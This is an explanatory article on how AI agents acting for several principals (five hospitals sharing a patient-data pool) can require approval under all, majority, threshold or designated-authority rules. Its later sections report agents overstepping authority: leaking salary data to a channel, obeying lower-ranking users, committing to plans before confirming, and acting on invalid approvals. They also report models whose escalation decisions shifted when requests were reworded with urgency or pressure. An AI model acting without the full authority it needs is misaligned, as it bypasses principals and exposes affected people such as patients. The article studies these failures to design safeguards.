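# Approval rules for AI agent actions that affect several principals: all, majority, threshold and designated authority

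## What does it mean for one agent action to have several principals?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions such as sending messages, editing files, paying invoices and querying databases. Some of these actions affect the interests or property of several people or organisations. An approval rule specifies whose agreement the agent needs before it acts and how to count the answers. The rule may require approval from everyone on its list, more than half of them, a fixed number, or one person whose decision binds the rest. Banks and armed forces used such rules long before AI agents existed.

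Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe such an agent as a loop in which the model plans a step, acts with its tools, observes the outcome, and repeats. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's output into real operations. The harness can also include approval checkpoints, which can stop an action the model proposes before it is carried out.

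### Five hospitals and one request

Five hospitals, A to E, have each contributed patient data to a shared pool, which one agent manages for all of them. A company asks the agent for a copy of the pool. The agent could send it in a single action, and nobody could recall the copy afterwards.

A principal is a person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, or whose authority an action needs. Each hospital is a principal here. The patients are affected parties, a wider class that includes anyone whose interests the action affects, whether or not anyone has to ask them. The company is also an affected party because it gains or loses depending on the answer, but the agent does not act for it, and the company's wanting the data does not authorise the agent to send them.

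The roster is the list of principals or roles whose approval counts for a given action. An approval is a recorded yes by one member of the roster to one exact action. The director of hospital B does not approve an action by remarking that she likes research partnerships, and if she approves a copy without birth dates, she has not approved one that includes them. A refusal is a recorded no, and silence counts as neither an approval nor a refusal.

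The decision rule determines whether the recorded approvals and refusals permit the action. Suppose A, B and C approve, D refuses, and E has not answered. Under a majority rule, the agent may send the copy. Under a rule that requires all five to approve, it may not, and even if D later approved, the agent would still need E's approval.

The word "principal" has a second sense in computer security, which causes some confusion. *AuthorityLens* (2026) defines a principal as an entity that receives authorizations and to which the system attributes their use. An agent can be a principal in this sense, so a log at the hospitals might list the agent's own account as the principal that sent the file. That entry would be correct, but it would not show whether C ever agreed.

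### Why the usual authorization falls short

OAuth is the common standard for letting one program use another service on a user's behalf. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, gives the example of a user who wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. Under the older practice, she would have given the printing service her password, which allowed far more access than the job required. With OAuth, the printing service requests access, and the user approves the request after logging in to an authorization server that the photo site trusts. The server then issues an access token, a string that represents permission with a limited scope and lifetime. The printing service presents the token to the photo site, which checks it and releases the photos. The photos have one owner, and the token gives the printing service part of her own access.

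This arrangement carries over to AI agents. The Model Context Protocol, the leading way to connect language models to outside tools, relies on OAuth 2.1, a later version of the same standard. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) observes that the Model Context Protocol and the Agent-to-Agent protocol, which connects agents to one another, standardise only coarse-grained scopes.

South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, shows how the single-owner assumption can fail. In the example, a chief financial officer has an agent answer questions in a chat channel where some members may not see the salary data that she can. The agent works under her permissions, so when a colleague asks about pay, it may look up the confidential figures and post them to the whole channel. This can happen even if no one has stolen a password and every token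 is valid. According to South, the agent lacks a standard way to limit itself to the permissions that all members of the channel share. Finer-grained access control can help, but it adds complexity. As of 2025, according to the paper, no popular protocol supported agents shared by several people.

The agent could avoid the salary leak by answering only from what every channel member may see. If P₁ to Pₙ are the sets of things that each of the n members may see, this is their intersection, P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ. The same rule fails for the hospitals. If no hospital alone may release the whole pool, then "release the pool" is in none of their sets, so it isn't in the intersection, and the agent could never send the copy, even if all five hospitals wanted it to. The intersection covers only what each member could do alone. A joint action is one that no member may take alone but several may take together,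 and it requires somebody to record a decision.

Vendors now sell shared agents. The AI developer Anthropic released Claude Tag on 23 June 2026. According to the security company Tenable, it lets anyone in a Slack channel give tasks to one agent. OpenAI also lets its customers add agents to Slack channels. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* explains why the agent no longer acts as the individual user in a shared channel. The agent has its own accounts, which an administrator sets up and ties to the workspace, and its permissions attach to the channel instead of the person. Anthropic says that what the agent can do in a channel "never changes based on who asked."

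This deals with the finance chief's problem, as long as the administrator doesn't connect anything that a member of the channel shouldn't see. One administrator sets the limits for everyone in advance, and any member can then trigger any action within them. That is probably tolerable inside a single company. But Hospitals A to E have no common administrator unless they appoint one, and by appointing one they would already be choosing a decision rule.

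OAuth does not require the resource owner to be one person. Hardt defines the owner as an entity capable of granting access, so the hospitals could form a consortium and make it the owner. The token would then prove that the consortium granted access, but the standard would not specify how the consortium reached that decision. Five directors may have voted, or one clerk may have clicked. The approval rule would be outside the protocol, and the service that releases the data could not check it.

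*Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is an Internet-Draft, which is a work in progress and not a standard. It describes the standard token as a two-party delegation from a user to an agent, and examines eleven uses of agents that are hard to fit into that model. None of them requires several owners to jointly approve one action. The closest is a telecom operator that assembles a service from several regional providers and needs a batch of authorizations, one from each provider for its own domain. Chen and colleagues call people in the patients' position data subjects, meaning people whom the data describe but who neither own the resource nor take part in the authorization. When an agent reads such data, the draft calls for evidence that names whose authority permits it.

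If a system doesn't specify how its principals' authority combines, an agent may act without all the authority it needs. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, separates "all-of" authority, where every relevant principal must have given authority, from "any-of" authority, where one qualified principal is enough. It warns that systems that default to any-of without saying so carry out actions whose chain of authority is incomplete. Under such a default, an agent with access to the whole pool and a token from hospital A could send all five hospitals' data on A's authority alone. *SARC* also notes that if A and B have agreed on limits between themselves, nobody can test an action against that agreement when only A's authority is present.

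### One shared agent, or an agent for each principal

The hospitals share a single agent, but much of the writing on "multi-principal" systems concerns several agents that each serve their own principal and act on shared property. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) gives the example of two engineers, Alice and Bob, whose coding agents can both edit one repository. Alice's agent begins repairing a fault in the login code while Bob's begins reorganising the same files to remove duplication. Neither engineer has authority over the other's agent, which is part of the paper's definition of a multi-principal session. Their edits may visibly conflict, one agent may silently overwrite the other's work, or the merged code may look plausible but make no sense.

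Alice and Bob have each properly authorized their own agent, and the problem is a conflict between two permitted actions. With one shared agent, there is only one action, and no second agent can object to it or take a conflicting action. The approval rule is then the main check that can stop the requested file transfer.

The two situations also differ in where a check can be placed. A shared agent runs in one harness, and the hospitals can agree to put a checkpoint there. If each hospital ran its own agent against the pool, B could not rely on a checkpoint inside A's agent, because A controls that software and could change it. The check would have to be at the pool itself. Reid and colleagues make the general point that when organisations bring their agents into a common environment under agreed rules, each loses the power to govern the whole on its own.

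Having one agent serve many people also conflicts with how developers build language models. *Org-Agent* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing agent systems mostly assume a single user. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces this assumption to the conversation format, which has one slot each for the system's instructions, the user and the assistant. When five people write, the software combines their messages in the single user slot and labels each with the sender's name. Training also usually reduces human preferences to a single score. This may help explain why leading models in the same paper's tests often failed to prioritize consistently when users' aims conflicted.

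Yang and colleagues also write the problem down formally. The agent picks the action a that solves

max Σᵢ wᵢ Uᵢ(a), subject to a ∈ F,

where Uᵢ(a) is how good the action is for user i, wᵢ is the weight that someone outside the model has given to that user, and F is the set of actions that the policy permits. (Their full version also makes Uᵢ depend on the user's private information and level of authority.) They put rules of precedence and access into F, as hard limits.

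An approval rule also belongs in F. If refusals only lowered the sum, a large enough gain for A, B, C and D would outweigh any objection from E, and the agent would send the copy. With the rule in F, the transfer is unavailable until the right approvals exist, however large the sum.

### Approval as a check and approval as consent

People require several approvals for two different purposes: to catch error and fraud, and to get the agreement of particular people because the matter is theirs to decide.

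The two-person rule is a check. In a Minuteman missile crew, two officers compare the code in a launch order with a sealed code from a safe. The safe has two locks, and each officer can open only one. They must then turn two keys at the same moment, in slots too far apart for one person to reach, and a crew in another control centre has to do the same. The officers confirm that the order is genuine, and nobody asks whether they favour the launch. Any two qualified officers can do this, and US Air Force policy expects each to be able to spot an incorrect or unauthorized step by the other. Banks use a milder version called maker-checker, in which one employee enters a transaction and another confirms it, so that a thief needs an accomplice and a second person can catch mistakes.

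Very similar equipment can be used to require consent. In 1963 Canada accepted American nuclear warheads on its soil, for use on Canadian Bomarc missiles, under dual-key control. Both governments had to authorize their use, so a second American officer, however competent, could not have stood in for Canada.

Now suppose that hospital A's data manager drafts the release to the company and A's security officer reviews it. The recipient's address is right, the file contains what the request describes, and both approve. This is an adequate check for errors, since two approvals from A would catch a mistyped address about as well as one from A and one from D, or perhaps slightly less well because colleagues may share a boss and habits. But the two approvals count as consent from A only. They do not give consent for B, C, D or E, whose patients' records are in the same file.

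Approvals can serve either purpose without serving the other. In the table's example, the check requires two qualified people who have examined the request, and consent requires all five hospitals.

| Approvals on record | Check | Consent |
|---|---|---|
| Two officers of A | Met | Not met: B, C, D and E are missing |
| One officer of A and one of B | Met | Not met: C, D and E are missing |
| One person with written authority to decide for all five | Not met: only one person has looked | Met |
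| One officer of each hospital | Met, if at least two of them examined the request | Met |

The difference matters when someone is away. If the security officer is ill, another qualified person can check the address just as well. If hospital E's director is ill, no one at A can replace her; E has to name a deputy. The difference also affects refusals. A checker who refuses has presumably found something wrong, so a corrected request may satisfy him. A hospital can withhold consent without having found any fault, and then a tidier version of the same request gives it no reason to change its answer.

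Many real procedures mix the two. In *SARC*'s example, the requester must authorize a purchase, a manager must approve it and the finance department must release the budget. Presumably, the manager is there mainly to catch a bad purchase, while finance has a say because it looks after the money. A rule that required only "three approvals" would ignore this difference and let three managers spend the finance department's budget. For the hospitals, each recorded approval must therefore name both the person who gave it and the hospital that person spoke for. If it names only the person, two approvals from A look the same as one from A and one from B.

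## Whose approval does an action need?

Suppose that hospital E, which had not answered the company's request, now refuses it. A, B and C approve, and D and E refuse. If the roster is the five hospitals, a majority rule lets the agent send the copy. But other rosters are defensible. A runs the servers that hold the pool, so it might claim the decision for itself. B, D and E might each have kept a right in the pooling agreement to decide on commercial use of the data. The patients might ask for two representatives, who would refuse. The answers and the majority rule are the same in every row of the table.

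| Roster | Approvals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All five hospitals | 3 of 5 | Send |
| A, which runs the servers | 1 of 1 | Send |
| B, D and E, which kept a right over commercial use | 1 of 3 | Do not send |
| The five hospitals and two patient representatives | 3 of 7 | Do not send |

Anyone who picks the roster after seeing the answers can determine the outcome. The hospitals therefore need to fix the roster before anyone counts the answers, and ideally before any request arrives, when none of them knows whom a given roster would favour. Adding or removing a member can change a majority result in either direction, while removing a member under unanimity can only help the request, because it removes a possible veto.

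The hospitals need something other than a vote to settle the roster, since a vote on it would need a roster of its own. Political philosophers call this the boundary problem and discuss it mostly for states. Democracy is rule by the people, but voting on who the people are leads to an infinite regress, as Lagerspetz (2015) points out in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*. Arrhenius adds in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* that a democratic method does not make a decision democratic if the wrong group uses it.

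### Ownership, rights and roles

The obvious starting point is to require approval from the owners of the resource. An agent can act on a resource only because someone who controlled it gave the agent access. Before the pool existed, E could keep its records to itself, and it would have had good reason never to contribute them if others could then give them away. The list of owners is also short, and the service holding the data can check it.

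The party that controls a resource may not own all of it. Hospital A controls the servers and could copy the whole pool tonight, but most of the records belong to other hospitals. Only A has a say if the test is control, whereas all five hospitals do if the test is ownership. Patients have a say only if the law treats them as owners of their records. Research on shared photos distinguishes several kinds of controller, because the person who posts a picture and the people in it may both claim control.

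A contract or statute can require the approval of someone who owns nothing, such as a charity that paid for the pool on condition that it could veto sales. This test holds the parties to their promises, and a court can enforce it. It puts B, D and E on the roster in the table's third row. However, it also preserves whatever bargaining power the parties had when they signed, and nobody invited the patients to negotiate the pooling agreement. Some patients may have signed consent forms that allow academic research but rule out commercial use, which would give them a legal claim that otherwise similar patients lack.

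Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* describes a related test, the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to all those, and only those, whom a decision subjects to its authority. If the release commits all five hospitals to a licence with the company, all five belong on the roster. The test excludes the patients because the licence gives them no duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy objects to this kind of exclusion with the example of a country that suffers from its neighbour's pollution without being subject to the neighbour's laws.

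Inside an organisation, approval rosters usually list roles rather than named people. The request then goes to someone who knows the subject and is accountable for the result, and the roster still works when that person leaves. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for governing company agents, separates an agent's ability to start an operation from the organisation's authority to approve it. It gives releasing sensitive information to outsiders as an example of an operation that may need a person's approval.

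But a role carries authority only within the organisation that created it. Salesforce has connected Slack to OpenShell, Nvidia's software for running agents, so that team members can use the chat to approve or reject an agent's request for more permissions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) judges that this may be adequate for a low-risk act within one organisation whose approvers are trustworthy, but is likely to be inadequate for a high-risk transaction among several parties. The data protection officer at A may have the right to approve an action for A, but her title gives her no authority at D. A hospital could create the role of patient advocate and put its holder on the roster, but it could also abolish the role.

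### Everyone the action affects

None of these tests reliably gives the patients a say, although their diagnoses are in the file and a leak could harm them in ways it could not harm any hospital. The all-affected principle would include them. It descends from a maxim of Roman private law that what touches all must be approved by all. In *The All Affected Interests Principle*, Warren (2017) argues for it on the grounds that people want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, because without one they are subject to forces they can barely control.

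*Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, by the political theorist Robert Goodin (2007), examines the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it. As Lagerspetz sets it out, Goodin's argument begins with a problem of timing. On the natural reading, a decision affects the people whose situation it changes. But who they are depends on what is decided, so nobody can list the eligible voters until the vote is over. If the hospitals send the copy, the patients' situation changes and they should have had a vote, but if the hospitals refuse, nothing changes for the patients and they had no claim to one.

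Goodin's remedy is to include everyone whom any available option could affect. This fits ordinary judgement in some cases. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one person is drowning while another decides whether to rescue him or buy a candy bar. Buying the candy bar doesn't change the drowning man's situation, but it would be odd to say that the choice didn't affect him.

The remedy is hard to limit, though, because any resource used for one purpose could have been used for another. The staff hours that A spends preparing the copy could have gone to a clinic abroad, so the clinic's patients have a possible interest in the decision too. Goodin accepts this and concludes that, in principle, we should give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in ..." He grants that this may be impractical and asks which feasible arrangement would come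 closest.

Lagerspetz objects that the principle by then no longer serves its purpose. It was meant to set boundaries, and it fails to do so if every workable version needs a boundary from another source. If the whole world can't decide a question, a country isn't automatically a better choice than a town just because it is larger, since the reasons against the world may also apply to the country. An agent that needs unanimous approval will never act if the roster of approvers is unbounded.

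Goodin also argues that including too many people on a roster does no harm, because those without a stake will vote at random and their votes will cancel out. But the random votes may not cancel out closely enough. Lagerspetz considers a case with a thousand affected people and a million unaffected ones. If each unaffected person tosses a coin, the gap between their yes and no votes is typically around a thousand (the square root of a million), which is as large as the whole affected group. Even if the affected people all voted the same way, they would lose about one time in six.

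Lagerspetz's own objection is that real voters don't toss coins. They vote from prejudice, mistaken ideas of their interests, or views about how other people should live, and they can then outvote the affected minority. Under unanimity, the votes of people with no stake don't cancel out, since a single refusal from one of them blocks the action.

### Keeping the roster finite

One reply is to give every affected party a vote but give most of those votes less weight. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, argue that the weight of a person's vote should depend only on how far that particular decision affects her interests. The foreign clinic's patients would then have almost no weight. But somebody has to measure the stakes, and each party has a reason to exaggerate its own. E may have supplied most of the records, while D supplied those of a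 few dozen patients with a rare disease whom a stranger could easily identify. It is not obvious which hospital has more at stake. Weights also make no difference under unanimity, because any refusal blocks the action.

Another reply is to require a minimum stake. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* bases claims to inclusion on people's essential interests in self-determination and self-development. Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, instead includes those affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and capacity to take. In the hospital example, this test excludes the foreign clinic, because the consortium has no authority to send A's staff there. It still includes the patients, because a leaked copy is a foreseeable risk. The roster is now finite but may still include hundreds of thousands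 of people, and under unanimity one patient who has moved and can't be reached would block the action.

Goodin later wrote of people who are "significantly affected". In a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Empowering Affected Interests* (2024), he suggests that outsiders might vote only on the kinds of law that systematically affect them, much as federal systems divide authority by subject. The patients could then have a say on releases to outsiders but not on the pool's software budget. This suits agents well because a protocol can attach a different roster to each type of action. Miller's *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* goes further and argues that nobody can settle who decides without also settling which issues they decide and to whom the decisions apply.

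People affected by an action can have a say in it without having a vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of acid rain from the United States falling on Canada. Canada can negotiate for less pollution or for compensation, and if the negotiation is fair and effective, that seems to satisfy the principle without giving Canadians a vote in American elections. For agents, Reid and colleagues propose clearance periods, in which a transaction waits before it becomes final so that principals can intervene. The hospitals could extend this to patients by giving them notice and, say, thirty days to object before the transfer, since nobody can recall the copy afterwards. If a patient objected, the hospitals could leave that patient's records out of the copy and still transfer the rest.

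It can be hard to find everyone who should be notified. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls identifying and notifying all affected parties a non-trivial challenge, giving the examples of someone who receives an agent's email and someone whose account an agent changes through another company's software. Hospitals have their patients' addresses, but some patients will never open the letter, and under a right to object the release can go ahead if they don't respond.

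Only agents, in the philosophical sense of beings who can act and decide, can vote, but many beings with interests are not agents. *Defining the demos* therefore proposes limiting what a group may do, just as a person's freedom does not extend to injuring others. The pool contains records of infants and of people too ill to answer a letter. A rule that no copy containing names or birth dates may leave, however the hospitals vote, protects them as much as anyone else.

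*Resourced Authority* (2026), a model for letting communities govern deployed agents, includes a similar idea. It requires that the stakeholders be a bounded, identifiable group and that the effects be reversible, and it leaves catastrophic or irreversible cases to the safety limits. Fixed limits and a chance to object would probably serve the patients better than seats on the roster, because two representatives among seven can be outvoted.

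### How assistants draw in people besides their user

The patients' position is common, and research on AI assistants has begun to describe it. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on assistants that are built around one user but come to involve other people. They selected 48 studies from five databases, covering January 2022 to September 2026, and found ten more through Google Scholar and citation trails. Of the 58 studies, 30 were preprints.

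The reviewers extracted 118 "risk instances" from these studies. Each is a traceable case in which another person's involvement led to a particular risk. The studies' evidence supports 94 of them, and the other 24 rest on argument. The review included only studies that described such a risk, so it can't show how often assistants go wrong.

It identifies five routes by which others are drawn in:

- several people use the same assistant, as the hospitals do;
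- one person's assistant writes to others or negotiates with them;
- separate users depend on the same hidden infrastructure, as when two people ran an application in separate sessions over a cache that did not distinguish between them;
- a user's mail, documents or other data contain information about people who never use the assistant;
- a microphone or camera picks up people nearby.

The patients are involved through the data. Only eight of the 123 involvements that the reviewers coded were of this kind, so there is little research on people in the patients' position.

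Chen, Lu and colleagues report that assistants sometimes prioritized a lower-ranking person's instruction or accepted superficial signs of identity as proof of ownership. Scheduling agents committed to plans before confirming that everyone affected was available. In one study of agents belonging to different users, an invalid approval resulted in a booking. Such a task can look successful, which makes it hard for the people whose authority the agent bypassed to find out.

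Researchers had built or tested responses to only 32 of the 118 risks. They had only proposed responses to another 70 and had none for the other 16. The tested responses include records that tie each user to a role and to particular resources, and extra approval for consequential operations. The reviewers found no demonstration that such controls reliably stop an invalid authorization from leading to a consequential action. For people who do not use the assistant, the working measures mostly limit what it captures, for instance by cropping video or filtering out a bystander's voice, which does not help a patient whose record is already in the pool.

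### Who compiles the roster

The five hospitals can escape the regress because each controlled its own records before the pool began and could have kept them out. If all five accept the roster when they join, none of them loses anything without agreeing to it. That protection is missing if one owner compiles the roster alone, since A could list only itself.

Once the agreement is written as a policy, software can look up which roles at which hospitals must approve each type of action. The policy can also state who may release the agent from a promise. It will miss some cases, and in those the agent should hold the action until the hospitals have extended the policy. The law can also require approval from parties the owners would rather leave out, such as an ethics committee, and the owners can't vote to remove them.

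If the requester compiles the roster, the decision rule hardly matters, because the company can list a single willing director and get unanimous approval. The requester may also be an insider, such as a head of research at A who wants the partnership and sincerely thinks that D has no interest in it.

An agent that compiles the roster may leave someone out. In *LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering*, Jhamtani, Andreas and Van Durme (2025) placed agents in fictitious organisations of 2 to 20 simulated people and had them work out from vague profiles whom to ask for information. On 500 questions, the best agent, which ran on GPT-4 Turbo, contacted on average 89% of the people it needed, and 61% of the people it contacted were needed. If an agent found each hospital with a probability of 0.89, independently of the others, it would find all five only about 56% of the time.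 Newer models probably do better. However, a missed person is easier to notice in this task than in an approval, because an agent that lacks information may notice the gap, whereas nothing in the file shows that E was never asked.

The agent may also wrongly decide that it needs nobody's approval. Sheshanarayana and Magar (2026), in *DiscernBench*, turned accident and emergency reports into 600 scenarios in which a model must comply with a request, refuse it or escalate it to a higher authority. The best of eight models working alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose correctly 73% of the time. It was wrong to grant about one in twelve of the requests it granted. Each scenario came in four wordings: neutral, urgent, backed by authority, and backed by social pressure. The same model gave the same answer to all four in only 78% of scenarios, so a requester could sometimes change the decision by rewording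 the request.

Dividing the judgement among three specialist agents, for policy, hidden harm and oversight, lowered average accuracy across the eight models from 59% to 55% and raised needless escalation from 4% to 28%. None of the eight models is current, and they only had to decide whether to escalate, which is easier than naming everyone who must agree.

An agent can still help by pointing out that a roster looks incomplete and holding the action while a person checks. It should not add the missing names itself, because under a majority rule an extra member can reverse the result, as the two patient representatives did.

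## What exactly do the rules all, majority, threshold and designated authority say?

Once the roster is settled, the hospitals still have to choose how to count its answers. Most common rules are the same rule with a different number in it. Let n be the number of members on the roster and k the number of approvals the rule requires. The agent may act if

number of approvals ≥ k.

"All" sets k = n, so the five hospitals need five approvals. "Majority" sets k = ⌊n/2⌋ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding down. That gives 3 when n is 5 and also when n is 4, because two of four is only half. "Any one" sets k = 1. A threshold rule allows k to be any whole number from 1 to n, so the other three rules here are special cases of it.

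A designated authority is a roster with a single member, so n and k are both 1. A single approval is also enough under "any one", so the two rules are easy to confuse. If the hospitals name A as their authority and A refuses, the agent may not send the copy, whatever the others want. Under "any one" of the five, the agent could send it if B approved, despite A's refusal.

Some authors write the threshold as a fraction of the roster. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) uses a fraction θ, greater than 0 and at most 1, and treats every value below 1 as a relaxation of unanimity that does not satisfy it. If hospital E refuses and the other four principals approve, approval reaches 80%, but E has not consented at all.

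The wording of a threshold determines whether a vote that exactly meets the fraction passes. Under the UK's *Companies Act 2006*, a special resolution needs "not less than 75%", so three of four members with one vote each can pass it. "More than 75%" would require all four.

### How many members can block

When an action needs approval from k of n members, the smallest group that can block it has n − k + 1 members. If that many withhold approval, at most k − 1 can approve, and the action fails. If only n − k withhold it, the other k can still approve. With five hospitals, blocking an action takes one hospital under "all", two under a four-of-five threshold, and three under a majority.

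The number of hospitals needed to approve an action and the number needed to block it always add up to n + 1. Raising k therefore makes an action easier to block, and no value of k makes both approving and blocking require a large group of hospitals.

Refusals and silences both count towards the n − k + 1 needed to block an action. Under a four-of-five rule, the agent can stop asking once two hospitals have refused, if answers are final. Two hospitals that have not answered may still approve, so their silence blocks the action only when the approval window closes.

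### When two incompatible actions can both pass

Suppose the company wants an exclusive copy of the pool, and a rival asks for one too. At most one request should pass. Let S be a set of k members who approve the first request and T a set of k members who approve the second. Adding the sizes of S and T counts their shared members twice, so

|S ∩ T| = |S| + |T| − |S ∪ T| ≥ 2k − n,

because S and T together cannot contain more than the n members of the roster.

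With k = 2 and five hospitals, 2k − n is −1, so two approving sets need not overlap. A and B can approve the company's request while C and D approve the rival's, which gives the agent valid permission for both. This can happen whenever k is at most n/2. With k = 4, the two sets share at least three members. If A, B, C and D approve one request and B, C, D and E approve the other, B, C and D have approved both.

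| Rule | Approvals to pass | Members to block | Smallest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Two of five | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Majority of five | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Four of five | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| All five | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Designated authority (A alone) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An overlap means that somebody must approve both requests for both to pass, so the software can prevent the conflict by refusing to record that person's second approval while the first stands. Without this check, C could approve the company's request under a majority rule on Monday, forget about it, and approve the rival's on Thursday.

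If the software lets members approve both requests, and up to f of them might do so by mistake or dishonestly, the two approving groups must share at least one member who would not. That requires 2k − n > f. A majority of five fails this test if even one member might approve both, while a four-of-five rule passes with up to two such members.

The guarantee can also disappear when members are added. If a sixth hospital joins and k stays at 3, 2k − n falls to 0, and two requests can each be approved by a different set of three hospitals. A rule requiring "more than half" would automatically have required four approvals.

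### What the majority is a majority of

Suppose A and B approve the request, and C, D and E do not answer. The two approvals are a majority of the votes cast, and even unanimous, but they are not a majority of the five members on the roster. A "k of n" rule always counts approvals against the full roster, whereas "majority" can mean a majority of either the roster or the votes cast.

One section of the *Companies Act 2006* defines the "simple majority" needed to pass an ordinary resolution in two ways. A resolution circulated in writing needs a majority of the total voting rights of all eligible members, while one decided by a show of hands at a meeting needs a majority of the votes cast. The Council of the European Union counts against its whole membership even in a meeting. According to its *Simple majority*, at least 14 of the 27 members must vote in favour, which is ⌊27/2⌋ + 1.

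Counting only the votes cast is risky for an agent, because a silence may just mean that a message got lost. If the request reaches only A and B, their two approvals decide the matter. A common remedy is a quorum, a minimum number of members who must answer, but then a member's refusal can cause the request to pass. Suppose the hospitals require three answers and a majority of the votes cast. A and B approve, while C and D stay silent. If E stays silent too, there are only two answers and the request fails. If E refuses, there are three answers, two of them approvals, and the agent sends the copy. This cannot happen when the majority is counted over the whole roster, because neither a refusal nor a silence adds an approval.

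The hospitals also need to settle what counts as one vote. Under the Act, on a show of hands, a proxy for several members who all give the same instruction has one vote. Suppose the five hospitals each have one vote as members of a company. A and B attend and vote against a proposal, while C, D and E all send the same proxy, with instructions to vote for it. The proposal loses by two to one on a show of hands, but wins by three to two on a poll, where the proxy can use all three members' voting rights. Software that counts accounts or messages can record one vote from a shared representative when the hospitals meant to count one for each hospital it represents.

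### Refusal, abstention and silence

An abstention is a recorded statement that a member takes no side. E might abstain because its director also sits on the company's board. Unlike silence, an abstention shows that the request reached E, and unlike a refusal, it does not express an objection. Under k of n, silence, refusal and abstention have the same final effect because none of them is an approval. If the rule is "all", an abstention blocks the action.

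Some unanimity rules allow a decision to pass when members abstain. The Council of the European Union's *How does the Council vote?* explains that the Council decides by unanimity in a few sensitive areas, which gives each member state a veto. But under Article 238 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, abstentions by members who are present or represented do not prevent the Council from adopting such acts, so a state has to vote against an act to veto it.

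If A, B, C and D approve and E abstains, the agent may send the copy under the Council's kind of unanimity but not under the strict kind. E may be happy to leave the decision to the others, but it needs to know beforehand that abstaining has that effect.

Refusals can also have a threshold of their own. He and Yu (2026), in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, propose a system in which several evaluators, most of them programs, judge each change that an agent wants to make to cloud infrastructure. Every evaluator can approve, reject or abstain. The policy sets an approval threshold k and a rejection threshold r, and it may give some evaluators a veto. The decision is then:

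- reject, if a veto holder rejects or at least r evaluators reject;
- approve, if no veto holder rejects, fewer than r evaluators reject and at least k approve;
- escalate, in every other case.

Suppose the hospitals set k = 3 approvals to pass a request and r = 2 refusals to block it, with no veto holders. If A, B and C approve while D and E refuse, the request fails, although a majority approved it. If E abstains, the request passes. If only A and B approve, C refuses and the others abstain, the request meets neither threshold and goes to a higher authority. A plain k of n rule would treat that last case as no permission.

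A rejection threshold also makes timing important. Under plain k of n, the agent can stop counting at the third approval because later refusals cannot change the result. With r = 2, if A, B and C approve and D refuses by noon, E could still reverse the outcome by refusing an hour later, so the agent has to wait until E answers or the approval window closes.

### Weights

A weighted rule gives each member i a weight wᵢ and sets a quota q. The agent may act if the weights of the members who approve add up to at least q. Suppose an action needs approval from A and at least one of B and C. Giving A a weight of 2, B and C a weight of 1 each, and setting the quota at 3 produces this rule. A reaches the quota with either B or C, but A alone has only 2, as do B and C together.

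*Quantifying Trust* (2026), which proposes a standard for payments in work done by AI agents, uses a threshold rule for releasing a person's money when their assistant agent has hired another agent. The assistant must sign, along with either the underwriter or the person. The paper describes this as two of three with the assistant as a mandatory signer. Under a plain two-of-three rule, the underwriter and the person could release the money without the assistant.

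The assistant and the underwriter can thus meet the signature rule without the person. But a further condition requires the person either to have paid for the underwriter's cover or to have expressly accepted the full risk.

Weights can be a misleading guide to each partner's influence. Suppose A supplied 50% of the records in a smaller pool, B 49% and C 1%, and the partners use these percentages as weights with a quota of 51. A and B can approve a release together, and so can A and C. B and C together have only 50, as does A alone. Weights of 2, 1 and 1 with a quota of 3 would let the same groups approve a release, so B has no more influence on the result than C, despite having 49 times the weight.

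A policy can require two counts instead of relying on a single set of weights. One of the qualified majorities in Article 238 requires at least 72% of participating Council members, representing at least 65% of the participating states' population. The hospitals could similarly require three approvals from hospitals that together supplied 65% of the records. If E supplied 40%, it could block any release alone.

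The article also has a provision for this problem. Under the ordinary qualified majority, opponents who represent more than 35% of the population can block a measure only if they number at least one more than the fewest members who could represent that share. If this rule applied to the records, E would need one other hospital on its side.

### Rules that weights cannot express

Suppose A and B run the main server for the pool together, and C and D run a backup together. Either pair may release the data, but one member from each pair, such as A and C, may not. The rule is "(A and B) or (C and D)", and no choice of weights and quota can reproduce it. Benaloh and Leichter (1990) proved this in *Generalized Secret Sharing and Monotone Functions*, while studying how to divide a secret, such as a cryptographic key, among several people.

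Their proof is short. Suppose there were suitable weights a, b, c and d with a quota q. A and B can approve together, so a + b ≥ q, and the heavier of the two must have at least q/2. Likewise, c + d ≥ q, so the heavier of C and D has at least q/2. These two members together reach q and can approve the release. But the rule does not let two members from different pairs approve it, so no such weights exist.

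A more everyday rule also cannot be expressed by giving each officer a weight and setting a quota q. Hospital A appoints two officers, A₁ and A₂, either of whom may approve for it, and hospital B likewise appoints B₁ and B₂. A release needs approval from one officer at each hospital. If suitable weights existed, A₁ and B₁ together would reach q, and so would A₂ and B₂, so the four weights would total at least 2q. But two officers from the same hospital cannot approve a release, so A₁ and A₂ together must fall short of q, and so must B₁ and B₂. The four weights would then total less than 2q, which is a contradiction.

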